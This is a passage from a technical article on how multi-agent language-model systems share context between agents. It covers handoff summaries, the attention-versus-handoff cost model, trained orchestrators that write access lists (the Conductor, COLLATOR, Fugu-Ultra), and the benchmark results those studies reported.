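A checker often doesn't need the author's reasoning, but an agent that continues a colleague's work needs to know what the colleague has done, found and decided. The designer can pass on the whole record, a summary, or only the result.

A long record can make the agent reading it less accurate, but a short summary can leave out something the agent needs. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer support agent that needs some order details to diagnose a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens. If all of it goes into the agent's context, the agent has to reason about the fault amid past purchases and shipping records. A second agent can read the history instead and pass on the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. But if the fault turns out to involve an earlier purchase, the support agent won't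 find it in the summary.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) puts both drawbacks into one model. A task consists of L steps and succeeds only if every step does. The main example is checking a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400, so a single agent that keeps everything has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context at step t. The alternative is to use a new agent for each transaction. Every agent after the first starts with the instructions and a 300-token summary from its predecessor, so no agent has more than 1,700 tokens in its context.

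Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context holds c tokens. The model uses the loss

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)),

which is close to ε itself when failures are rare. If steps fail independently, the chance that the whole task succeeds is e^(−total loss), so the design with the smaller total loss wins.

The attention tax is the extra loss that the single agent suffers at step t because its context is longer than a fresh agent's:

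aₜ = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k).

c₀ is the length of the instructions, k the number of tokens each step adds, and s the length of the summary. The handoff tax, h, is the extra loss from what the summary leaves out. A developer measures it by running the same steps once from the summary and once from the full record, then correcting for the difference in length.

With one agent per step, there are L − 1 handoffs. Fresh agents therefore win when

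a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1)h,

or in other words, when the average attention tax is larger than the handoff tax.

Suppose the loss rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc. The attention tax at step t is then λ(k(t − 1) − s). Over steps 2 to L, the average of t − 1 is L/2, so the average attention tax is λ(kL/2 − s). Fresh agents win when this exceeds h, which happens when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

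For the ledger, Anchan and Sen choose g₀ = 0.002, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The threshold is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so one agent should check ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and fresh agents should check longer ones. If h is 0.05, fresh agents are better only for ledgers of 52 or more transactions.

With 10 transactions, the single agent's total loss is 0.18, so its chance of success is e^(−0.18), or 84%. With fresh agents, the loss is 0.009 for the first and 0.0305 for each of the other nine, including the handoff tax. Their total loss is 0.2835, which gives a 75% chance of success. With 40 transactions, the total loss is 1.92 for the single agent and 1.20 for the fresh agents, so the fresh agents are more likely to succeed. The last column of the table applies the same formulas to agents that each check five transactions.

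| Transactions | One agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 40 | 15% | 30% | 49% |

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/(λk)), which is about 4.5 here. With chunks of that size, splitting the task is already worthwhile at eight transactions, so the threshold of 22 applies only when agents hand over after every transaction.

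If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, every handoff loses information and gains nothing. Tran and Kiela's data processing argument covers this case. The model also gives a rule for the summary's length. A longer summary leaves out less information but lengthens the next agent's context, so the writer should add detail until the accuracy gained from one more token of information equals the accuracy lost to the longer context.

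### One agent that clears its context

None of this depends on having more than one agent. Suppose a company has five separate ledgers. If one agent works through all of them in a single context, its losses from length grow with the square of the total number of transactions. If each ledger gets a fresh context, those losses grow only in proportion to the number of ledgers. A single agent that clears its context after each ledger and keeps a short summary of the result reads the same text as a team of five would, so Anchan and Sen's model predicts the same accuracy for both.

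A team of five can still finish sooner, because its agents work at the same time. But comparing a team with one agent whose context keeps growing doesn't show that the team itself helps. The fairer comparison is with one agent that clears its context at the same points.

### How well the model predicted real runs

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI language model, on ledgers in which some transactions refer back to an amount 3 to 12 steps earlier. They measured how often the single agent's steps failed at each context length, and the handoff tax on a separate set of 100 ledgers. They used these measurements to predict how often one agent, and a chain of agents with five transactions each, would process a ledger correctly. The predictions leave out percentage fees, because a fee calculated from a wrong balance is wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

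| Transactions | One agent: predicted / observed | Agents with five each: predicted / observed | Correct final balance: one agent / five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The chain beat the single agent at all three lengths, and the predictions were within nine points of the results. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. Because it reread its whole context at every step, it used 2 million input tokens on a ledger of 100 transactions, ten times as many as the chain.

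The experiment doesn't test the threshold. The model's estimate was 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, and the shortest ledgers had 20. The estimate of the handoff tax is also so uncertain that the true value could be zero.

In a pilot study, the size of the attention tax depended heavily on what counted as a failure. The same model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the number wrong 5.5% of the time with no extra text and 6.0% of the time with the full 63,000 tokens. But the share of responses that left out the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Most of those responses still had the right number, so a person would have accepted them, but a program looking for the answer line would have rejected them. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, which would be much simpler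 than adding agents.

### What a short message should contain

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of handoff on 739 unfinished tasks. In one task, an agent had already updated a customer's address, and the next agent only had to report the result. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task. The three short forms had the same token limit.

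| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Structured list of facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The most recent part of the history, word for word | 44.7% |
| Summary in prose | 42.8% |

All six models tested did best with the full history. These histories were short enough for the models to read in full, so the extra text probably distracted them little. When GPT-5.4 was given the correct current state of the task, its pass rate was 85.3%. Much of the remaining difficulty was therefore in working out from the history what was still true and what was left to do.

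The structured list scored higher than the recent history for all six models under the main scoring rule. Under a stricter rule that also required the reported order status to match, the list scored higher only with GPT-5.4. The advantage of a structured format is therefore less certain than that of the full history.

The short forms lose more when agents hand over repeatedly. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had agents explore 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, an agent has to set two dials and press two buttons in the right order and in time. Each world allows eight attempts, scored from 0 to 5. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average score over the last four attempts in the ten worlds where handoffs lowered its score most.

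| What the agent has at the start of an attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and the latest attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the records of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
| The records of all attempts, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
| The records of all attempts, with the same agent throughout | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full records of the earlier attempts did as well as the agent that had made them. Condensing the records into one note lowered the score by 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8. The losses were smaller over all 56 worlds, where the average score was 4.41 with the same agent throughout, 4.16 with notes written from the records, and 3.77 with notes written from previous notes.

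The worlds' designer fitted every rule into 300-character notes, which raised the score to 4.96, so the length limit wasn't the main obstacle. But some rules become visible only when an agent compares several attempts. An agent that has seen one attempt doesn't know which observations will matter later, so it leaves out some that its successors need and can't recover. Asking for a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score in the ten difficult worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because the writers had room for observations they couldn't yet explain.

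Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the working agents' contexts and giving it to whichever agent writes the next summary. Only that agent then has to read a long context.

The best choice can also depend on which model takes over. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) is named for the disadvantage of continuing a record that a different model produced. On software repair tasks, discarding the record raised the success rate when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, but lowered it when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. This is probably because a weak model's record contains more false starts, while a strong model's record contains work that its successor couldn't easily repeat.

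### Full detail about one agent at a time

An orchestrator that supervises several agents doesn't need the same amount of detail about all of them. Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, tested an orchestrator that answers questions from agents working on different tasks, such as writing a search tree, surveying research and cleaning a data file. When an agent asks a question, the orchestrator receives that agent's task, earlier exchanges and current output, but only a status line of about 25 tokens for each of the others. The baseline orchestrator receives every agent's full context on every call.

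| Agents | Correct answers: one full context | Correct answers: all full contexts | Difference | Tokens in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 36.7 points | 561 / 1,191 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 38.7% | 58.0 points | 633 / 1,720 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 21.0% | 69.0 points | 816 / 2,883 |

The agents in these runs were scripts that asked prepared questions, and an answer counted as correct if it contained at least one expected keyword. The orchestrator ran on MiniMax-M2.7, which can read more than 200,000 tokens. Even the longest baseline context filled less than 2% of that, so length alone is an unlikely explanation. The orchestrator seems to have mixed up the agents. With three agents, 57% of the baseline answers contained keywords from another agent's task, compared with 3% when the orchestrator saw one full context.

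Patel also tested a case that should have favoured the baseline, in which five agents built successive parts of one recommendation system. Seeing one agent's full context still scored 94.0%, while seeing every agent's full context scored 56.7%.

The gains were smaller when language models replaced the scripts and wrote their own questions. With three agents, the orchestrator was right 79.8% of the time when it saw one agent's full context and 62.6% when it saw every agent's. With five, the figures were 83.7% and 63.3%. The baseline no longer got worse as the team grew, though Patel didn't test ten real agents. These runs also used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and were graded by a model instead of by keywords, so the real agents' questions may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

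### When earlier work narrows a design

The tasks in the tests so far had right answers. In design work, a team may want to consider several options before choosing one, and a colleague's record can steer it towards the option that the colleague chose. *When Context Hurts* (Vigraham, 2026) tested this on ten software design tasks. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked separately and then combined their ideas. Some teams received material from an earlier team that had worked on the same task.

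The seven conditions differed in what the new team received: the earlier team's full transcript, a list of its decisions with the options and reasons, a polished design document, only its rejected options, only its code, an unrelated technical document, or nothing. Each task had 20 runs per condition. A model then checked which of the task's known design choices the new team had discussed. The table shows the average share of those choices discussed for four of the tasks.

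| Task | Nothing | Transcript | Rejected options | Code | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiter (caps how often users can send requests) | 3% | 59% | 70% | 37% | 39% |
| Training pipeline for machine learning | 36% | 23% | 31% | 26% | 44% |
| Kubernetes operator (manages software on many machines) | 48% | 26% | 43% | 33% | 47% |
| LRU cache (discards the data used least recently) | 54% | 48% | 57% | 49% | 52% |

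The rate limiter is a convergent task, meaning that teams given no material nearly all settle on one standard design. All six kinds of document, including the unrelated one, made these teams discuss more choices. On the other nine tasks, where teams already considered several choices, transcripts always lowered the average number discussed, and five of those drops were statistically significant. The list of rejected options caused no significant drop on any task, so it was the safest material to pass on.

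Vigraham proposes predicting whether passing on material will help by running the team once without any. Across the ten tasks, the share of choices discussed without material correlates at −0.82 with the gain from the most helpful document. But this depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter, and the correlation across the other nine is only about −0.23. Six of the experiment's seven significant improvements were also on the rate limiter. The harm from transcripts is therefore better supported than the rule for predicting when material will help.

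The rule also failed when instructions caused the convergence, apparently because the documents passed on could change a habit but not override an instruction. Giving teams a code skeleton for a task scheduler and telling them to extend it cut the share of choices they discussed from 27.5% to 10.5%. Passing on a transcript or rejected options then lowered that share slightly further.

The experiment measured how many choices the teams discussed, not how good their designs were. A team that inherits a sound decision may have good reason not to discuss it again. The harm matters most when the designer wants new alternatives. In that case, the new team can write its own proposals before reading the earlier team's record.

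### Why developers gave opposite advice

In June 2025, two companies published seemingly opposite advice within a day of each other. Writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents should share complete records, not just individual messages. Anthropic described its team of research agents, whose subagents start with fresh contexts.

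In Yan's example, one subagent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. Even if both receive the original request, they may choose different visual styles because neither sees the small decisions the other makes. An agent that combines the parts then has to reconcile the differences. Yan recommended using one agent with a single continuous context and, for very long tasks, adding a separate model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions.

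Subagents don't need each other's records when their searches don't affect one another. For example, one of Anthropic's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, and agents can look up each company's board separately. On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. Part of this gain probably came from using more tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks were a poor fit for such teams because they have fewer parts that agents can do independently.

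The two companies' later advice is closer together. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, published in April, reports that Cognition now uses several agents but still lets only one of them write code at a time. The right amount of context depends on what the other agents do:

- A code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the author. Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which reports to act on.
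- A stronger model that gives advice gets a copy of the working agent's full context. The working agent may not know which details matter, so letting it choose what to send could hide the problem. If the copy lacks an important file, the adviser should ask the working agent to read it and not guess.

Yan gives no comparison figures for either arrangement. The reviewer's bug count shows that a fresh context can be useful, but not that it beats a shared one. Song's experiment found no clear difference between the two.

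Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends starting with a single agent, because multiple agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for the same task. Developers who do split the work should divide it by the information each part needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, since the reasons for its choices are already in its context. Separate agents can research Asian and European markets, or build two software components once developers have fixed how the components will communicate.

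In Anthropic's account of its research system, subagents save their complete output as files and send the lead agent only a short reference to each one. This keeps the lead agent's context small, and an agent that needs the original code, data or report can open the file instead of relying on another agent's description.

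## Letting a trained model write the access lists

An access rule fixed in advance applies to every question. But a programmer agent may need to see another agent's plan, while agents may do better on a factual question if they answer separately. An orchestrator can instead write new access lists for each question, and several groups have trained models to do this by rewarding them when the team's answer is right.

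### How the Conductor works

Nielsen and colleagues, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, published the Conductor in December 2025. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), much smaller than most of the models it directs. Its seven workers are the ones in the Mixture-of-Agents comparison, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor reasons briefly and then writes three lists instead of answering the question itself. The lists give the worker, the subtask and the access list for each of up to five steps.

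In the earlier example, where one agent devises an algorithm and another turns it into Python, the user asks for a program that counts the "complete" subarrays of an array. A subarray is an unbroken stretch of the array, and it is complete if it contains as many different values as the whole array. For example, the complete subarrays of 1, 2, 2 are "1, 2" and "1, 2, 2". The Conductor writes a workflow with two steps.

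| Step | Worker | Subtask | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm | Empty |
| 2 | Model 0 | Implement the previous agent's algorithm in Python | All |

In the Conductor's notation, the access lists are [[], ["all"]]. Code first sends Model 2 the question and the first subtask. It then sends Model 0 the second subtask, preceded by the first subtask and Model 2's reply as earlier messages in a conversation. Model 0's program is the team's answer.

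The first access list has to be empty because there is nothing to read yet. The only access decision is whether Model 0 reads the algorithm, and in this case the subtask determines the answer.

The Conductor writes every access list before any worker has started. It can plan for a checker to read a solution, but it can't decide to withhold a solution after seeing that it's wrong. A second version reads the team's final output and either accepts it or writes another workflow. This raised the score on BigCodeBench from 37.8% to 40.0%, about three more right answers out of 148, and on GPQA from 81.3% to 82.3%, about two more out of 198. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, stayed at 66.7%.

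### One reward for the whole workflow

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, with a simple reward:

- 0 if code can't read the three lists
- 0.5 if the workflow runs but the answer is wrong
- 1 if the answer is right

For each training question, the Conductor writes 64 workflows and the workers carry them out. The training method compares each workflow's reward with the others in its group:

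advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 16 of the 64 workflows give the right answer and the other 48 run but give a wrong one. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each successful workflow has an advantage of 1.73 and each unsuccessful one has −0.58. Training makes the Conductor more likely to write the successful workflows and less likely to write the others. If all 64 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the Conductor learns nothing from that question.

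The Conductor trained for 200 iterations, with four questions in each. It learned from 51,200 workflows, an average of 64 per question, though the training set had only 960 problems.

The drawback is that training assigns the same advantage to the choice of workers, the subtasks and the access lists. Suppose the last worker can't see a useful plan but is strong enough to succeed anyway. Training then makes hiding the plan more likely. Over thousands of workflows such accidents should partly cancel out, but the reward for one workflow doesn't show which access list helped. *TeamGym*'s trained coordinators had the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field up to May 2026, found that methods for crediting single messages were especially rare.

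The reward also doesn't include cost, so training pushes the Conductor to choose an empty access list over "all" only if the empty list makes right answers more common.

### The patterns it writes

The trained Conductor uses three steps on average, although the reward doesn't discourage using five. On MMLU it usually writes one or two steps, and on LiveCodeBench often three or four. Most of the published examples follow one of three patterns.

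| Pattern | Access lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent |  | Answer a question about a short news story |
| Tree | [[], [], ["all"]] | Work out two people's ticket costs separately, then compare them |
| Sequence with full sharing | [[], ["all"], ["all"]] | Understand a programming problem, plan a solution, write the program |

In the ticket example, one worker calculates that four $20 tickets cost $60 at a 25% discount, and another calculates that five cost $70 at a 30% discount. Neither needs the other's result, so both their access lists are empty. A third worker reads both results and subtracts. In a more unusual pattern, the Conductor prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan the subtasks and instructs the other workers to follow that plan.

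The Conductor's prompt already contains much of the idea behind these strategies, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as emerging from training. It explains that an empty list makes a worker attempt its subtask alone, and it includes four example workflows from earlier training runs. Both standard examples that the paper prints are trees, and the paper later illustrates trees for factual questions with a medical question from these examples. A Conductor trained without any examples scored 7 points lower on MATH500 and 9 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Training clearly changed how often the Conductor uses each pattern and for which questions. Early in training, for instance, it rarely had one worker check another's answer.

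An open access list doesn't guarantee that a worker sees anything useful. In one case, the user had asked for only a final answer, and a smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters mistakenly applied that instruction to the first worker, telling it to give a final result "without explanations". The Conductor then asked a second worker to verify the result and set its access list to "all", but there was no reasoning for it to check.

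### Scores in 2025

The next table compares the Conductor with the best single worker on each set of questions. The limited setting, also used in the Mixture-of-Agents comparison, had short outputs and minimal reasoning. In the full setting, the models could reason for as long as their developers allowed.

| Questions | Limited: best worker / Conductor | Full: best worker / Conductor |
|---|---|---|
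| MATH500 | 85.3% / 89.3% | 99.0% / 99.4% |
| MMLU | 91.5% / 93.1% | 93.5% / 94.1% |
| RLPR | 39.6% / 42.6% | 42.2% / 44.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5% / 64.3% | 82.9% / 83.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 46.7% / 66.7% | 90.8% / 93.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 35.8% / 37.8% | 37.5% / 37.9% |
| GPQA | 75.3% / 81.3% | 84.8% / 87.5% |

The Conductor beat the best worker every time, and it was not trained on any problems from the last three sets. According to Nielsen and colleagues, its scores of 83.9% on LiveCodeBench and 87.5% on GPQA were records when they published. Newer models have since passed them. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 working alone had scored 93.6% on GPQA.

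The lead shrinks on all seven sets when the workers can reason freely, falling from 6.8 points to 1.0 on LiveCodeBench. Extra steps in a workflow seem to give much of the same benefit as longer reasoning inside one worker. The tests of access lists below used the limited setting, so the effects of the lists may also be smaller with workers that reason at length.

The Conductor also used few tokens in the limited setting. On MMLU it used 735 tokens per question, about half as many as a vote among five samples from GPT-5, and was nearly two points more accurate. Over the first four sets it averaged 1,820 tokens and 72.4% accuracy. Mixture-of-Agents, whose final reader made poor use of GPT-5's programs on LiveCodeBench, averaged 62.1% accuracy.

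### All, nothing or named steps

The main version of the Conductor gives each worker either everything written so far or nothing. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can select individual steps. For example, the list [0, 2, 3] gives a worker the outputs of the first, third and fourth steps.

| Questions | All or nothing | Named steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.33 ± 0.58 | 88.67 | −0.66 |
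| MMLU | 93.14 ± 0.36 | 93.55 | +0.41 |
| RLPR | 42.63 ± 0.65 | 42.28 | −0.35 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.29 ± 2.01 | 61.24 | −3.05 |

The paper gives standard errors only for the main version. If the other version's scores vary as much, the standard error of each difference is √2 times larger, or 2.8 points on LiveCodeBench. The three-point gap there is then barely more than one standard error, and the other gaps are even smaller relative to their standard errors. These standard errors come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't include variation between training runs. The results give no reason to think that either version is better.

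They are also weaker evidence about precise access lists than they seem, because short workflows leave little to choose. With all-or-nothing lists, each step after the first can read either all the earlier outputs or none, while lists that name steps let it read any combination of them.

| Steps in the workflow | Possible sets of lists: all or nothing | Possible sets of lists: named steps |
|---|---|---|
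| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,024 |

The two versions have the same options in workflows of one or two steps, which are typical on MMLU. With three steps, naming steps adds four possibilities, but three of them waste a call because no worker reads one of the first two outputs. The useful one is a chain in which the third worker reads only the second's output. The two versions can differ much more with four or five steps. The Conductor writes workflows that long for hard programming problems, but a small model then has far more combinations to learn from the same number of attempts. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a larger Conductor might benefit.

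### How much of the gain comes from the access lists

Nobody knows how much the Conductor gains from controlling access. An experiment could measure this by rerunning its workflows with the same workers and subtasks but with every access list set to "all", or every list set to empty. Nielsen and colleagues ran neither version.

The paper's other experiments suggest that the choice of workers matters a great deal. With GPT-5 as every worker in the full setting, the Conductor still wrote subtasks and access lists but lost most of its lead.

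| Questions | GPT-5 alone | Conductor, all workers GPT-5 | Conductor, mixed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.8% | 33.5% | 37.9% |
| GPQA | 82.3% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

With GPT-5 in every role, the subtasks, the access lists and the extra calls together added between 0.3 and 2.5 points. The largest gain, 2.5 points on AIME, is less than one question out of 30. Access control may help more in mixed teams, where a weak worker's mistake can mislead a strong one, but that is also untested here.

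Training seems to have helped the Conductor mostly by teaching it which worker to use. Nielsen and colleagues gave its job to Gemini 2.5 Pro without any training and let it choose among the three strongest workers. Gemini matched the trained Conductor on AIME and GPQA but scored only 70.3% on LiveCodeBench, against 83.9%. They attribute the shortfall to Gemini misjudging the workers, for example by not knowing that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker at these programming problems. GPT-5, choosing among all seven workers, scored 50.9% on LiveCodeBench, well below what it scores alone. It often gave weak models important jobs, such as the final check before the answer went to the user.

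The tailored subtasks also helped. In another run, every worker got the same instruction, "Solve the user question", and the Conductor learned only which workers to call and what they should read. This version scored 5.7 points lower on LiveCodeBench but less than one point lower on the other three sets.

### Emptying every list

In *COLLATOR*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran half of the missing experiment on a similar system. COLLATOR is a trained orchestrator that writes each agent's duty, picks one of three model sizes (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters) and lists the earlier agents whose outputs the agent reads. In one test, they emptied all the access lists. The last column below gives the standard error of the difference, which is estimated from the number of questions and treats the two runs as separate samples.

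| Questions | Lists as written | All lists empty | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (1,531 questions) | 84.3% | 80.9% | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| GSM8K (1,319 questions) | 94.3% | 93.3% | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |
| AQuA, algebra (254 questions) | 86.2% | 83.9% | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

Only the difference on MMLU is clearly larger than chance. On GSM8K, the agents answered about 13 fewer of the 1,319 questions correctly when they couldn't read anything.

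COLLATOR returns the last agent's output, so when that agent reads nothing, it answers alone and the other agents' work goes unused. The test therefore doesn't compare COLLATOR with independent voting. It shows that reading something was better than reading nothing in a workflow designed for reading. Chen and colleagues didn't test the workflow with every list set to "all", so the result doesn't show that COLLATOR's choice of what to read was better than reading everything.

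The teams used 9% to 60% more tokens, weighted by model size, even though agents that read nothing have shorter contexts. So something besides the access lists also changed. Either the agents wrote more, or the orchestrator called more agents or larger ones.

Chen and colleagues tested fixed teams in which agents read everything, but those teams had no tailored duties or choice of model size. Across six sets of questions, fixed all-to-all teams averaged 88.4%, trees 88.5%, random graphs 88.1% and chains 87.0%, while COLLATOR averaged 90.7%. All-to-all teams, trees and random graphs scored almost the same, so the orchestrator's advantage may come as much from the duties and model sizes as from the access lists.

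### Testing one entry at a time

COLLATOR's training also deals with the problem of shared credit. After running a workflow, the training program sometimes deletes one entry from an access list, runs the edited workflow and calculates

ΔR = reward with the entry − reward without it.

Suppose an access-list entry lets a checker read a solver's output, and the team gets the right answer. If removing the entry makes the answer wrong, ΔR is positive, and training makes the orchestrator more likely to write the entry. If the answer stays right without the entry and the team uses fewer tokens, ΔR is negative, and training makes the orchestrator less likely to write it. The adjustment applies only to the text of that entry. The program tests duties and model sizes the same way.

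Unlike the Conductor's reward, COLLATOR's includes a bonus for using few tokens and a small penalty for every agent and every entry in an access list. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary all-to-all reading. These choices build in a preference for short lists, so the orchestrator didn't have to learn one on its own.

When Chen and colleagues left out the test of single entries, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, which could be chance. Adding the test cut token use by 11% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 38% on AQuA. As with sparse debate and AgentPrune, the token saving is easier to establish than the gain in accuracy. With all three kinds of edit, training used about 22% more tokens, because the program has to run the edited workflows too.

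### Isolating agents that use tools

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) describes Fugu-Ultra, a commercial system built on the Conductor. It uses the same rewards and five-step limit, with newer workers that include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The workers can also use tools, for example to search a user's files, edit code and run programs.

Tools complicate access because each worker now produces a long record of actions as well as a reply. A single agent usually keeps every tool call and its result in one transcript. If several workers shared one transcript, each would see every earlier search and failed attempt before its turn. Sakana AI warns that this leads to "orchestration collapse", in which the first worker's approach determines the approach of every later worker. Later workers then add little, and the team loses the benefit of using different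 models.

Fugu-Ultra therefore keeps a separate transcript for each worker within a workflow, but shares the record of earlier workflows.

| Material | When a worker sees it |
|---|---|
| Its own actions in the current workflow | Always |
| Other workers' output in the current workflow | Only through its access list |
| Tool calls from earlier workflows in the conversation | Always |

Suppose a user asks for a bug fix and then for a test of the fix. During the first request, a second worker with an empty access list can't see which files the first worker opened. A third worker whose list is "all" reads what the first two reported. By the second request, all the workers can see the tool calls from the first request, so they don't each have to open the same files again to find out what the program does.

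One of the report's examples shows the purpose of isolation. In a task from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair problems, a program gave an error when a user registered a second device for one-time passwords. Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server's code but didn't find the cause. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 examine the problem from scratch, and GPT-5.5 found that the fault was in the user's program, not on the server. Opus read this finding and wrote the fix. GPT-5.5 might have spent longer on the server if it had started from Opus's work, though Sakana AI didn't test this.

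The isolation has two gaps. The workers act on the same files and programs, so one worker can come across another's changes whatever its access list contains. Sharing memory between workflows could also bring back the problem that isolation is meant to prevent, because if the first workflow spent an hour on the server, every worker in the second can see that it did. Vigraham found that an earlier team's transcript narrowed the choices a new team discussed, even when nobody told the new team to follow it.

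### Final readers that repaired wrong answers

Sakana AI describes two questions on which Fugu-Ultra used a tree with two workers and a final reader. Both come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

One question was about the outcome of a particular position in the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III. Gemini 3.1 Pro got a unit's defence value wrong, and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule of the game. A second Gemini agent read both attempts and combined their correct parts to reach the right answer. A vote couldn't have done this, because neither attempt was fully correct. Combining them worked because their errors were different. If GPT-5.5 had read Gemini's attempt first, it might have copied the wrong defence value.

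The other question was about the Crowley–Nordström invariant, a number that helps mathematicians tell certain seven-dimensional spaces apart. Gemini and Opus disagreed about one integer in the solution. A vote would have tied, but GPT-5.5, as the final reader, redid that part of the calculation and found the error. Here the two attempts mainly showed GPT-5.5 where to look. It might have solved the problem alone.

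Fugu-Ultra chose Gemini as the final reader for the question that relied on obscure facts and GPT-5.5 for the mathematics. Mixture-of-Agents can't make this choice because its final reader is fixed. But Sakana AI selected both examples from successful runs and doesn't report how often a final reader turned a correct attempt into a wrong answer.

### An argument for isolation, not a measurement

Sakana AI calls isolation "necessary", but it gives no results with isolation turned off and doesn't report how often orchestration collapse occurs without it. The claim is plausible, since agents in other experiments often followed what they read, but the size of the effect in Fugu-Ultra is unknown.

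The report's closest comparison is with Fugu, a faster system that writes no access lists. Fugu picks one worker for each input and can switch workers between turns in a long task. In one programming task, Opus took over after GPT-5.5 ran into a conflict between two versions of the code, so the workers seem to continue one another's work without isolation.

| Test | Best single worker | Fugu | Fugu-Ultra |
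|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 69.2% | 59.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 78.2% | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 88.5% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.8% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| GPQA | 94.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.9% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 94.8% | 86.6% | 93.6% |

Fugu and Fugu-Ultra each beat the best single worker on seven of the report's 11 tests. Fugu uses no access lists, so choosing a good worker for each input was enough to beat every individual model on most tests. On Terminal-Bench, where Fugu switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus during a task, it came within two points of Fugu-Ultra.

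Fugu-Ultra's largest lead over Fugu, almost 15 points, is on SWE-Bench Pro. Isolation could be part of the reason, but the systems also differ in how they were trained, how many calls they make and whether workers get tailored subtasks. Fugu scored 10 points below Opus alone on that benchmark, which suggests it often picked the wrong worker or switched at the wrong time. Sakana AI took most of the scores for single workers from the models' developers or public leaderboards, so small gaps may reflect different test conditions.

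Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) reports higher scores for Fugu-Ultra's successor on several tests of coding and reading charts, but it doesn't compare results with and without isolation, so the question remains open.

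## How to test whether an access rule helps

Neither Sakana AI nor Chen and colleagues compared their access lists with full sharing. A designer can make that comparison for a new system by running the same questions through five arrangements, or arms, that differ, as far as possible, only in what the agents read.

### The five arms

All five arms use the same models, instructions and token budget.

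| Arm | What the agents read | Likely mistake without this arm |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with everything | All the source material | Using a team when one agent would do as well |
| Separate answers with a vote | Their own material only | Crediting messages with a gain that came from having several attempts |
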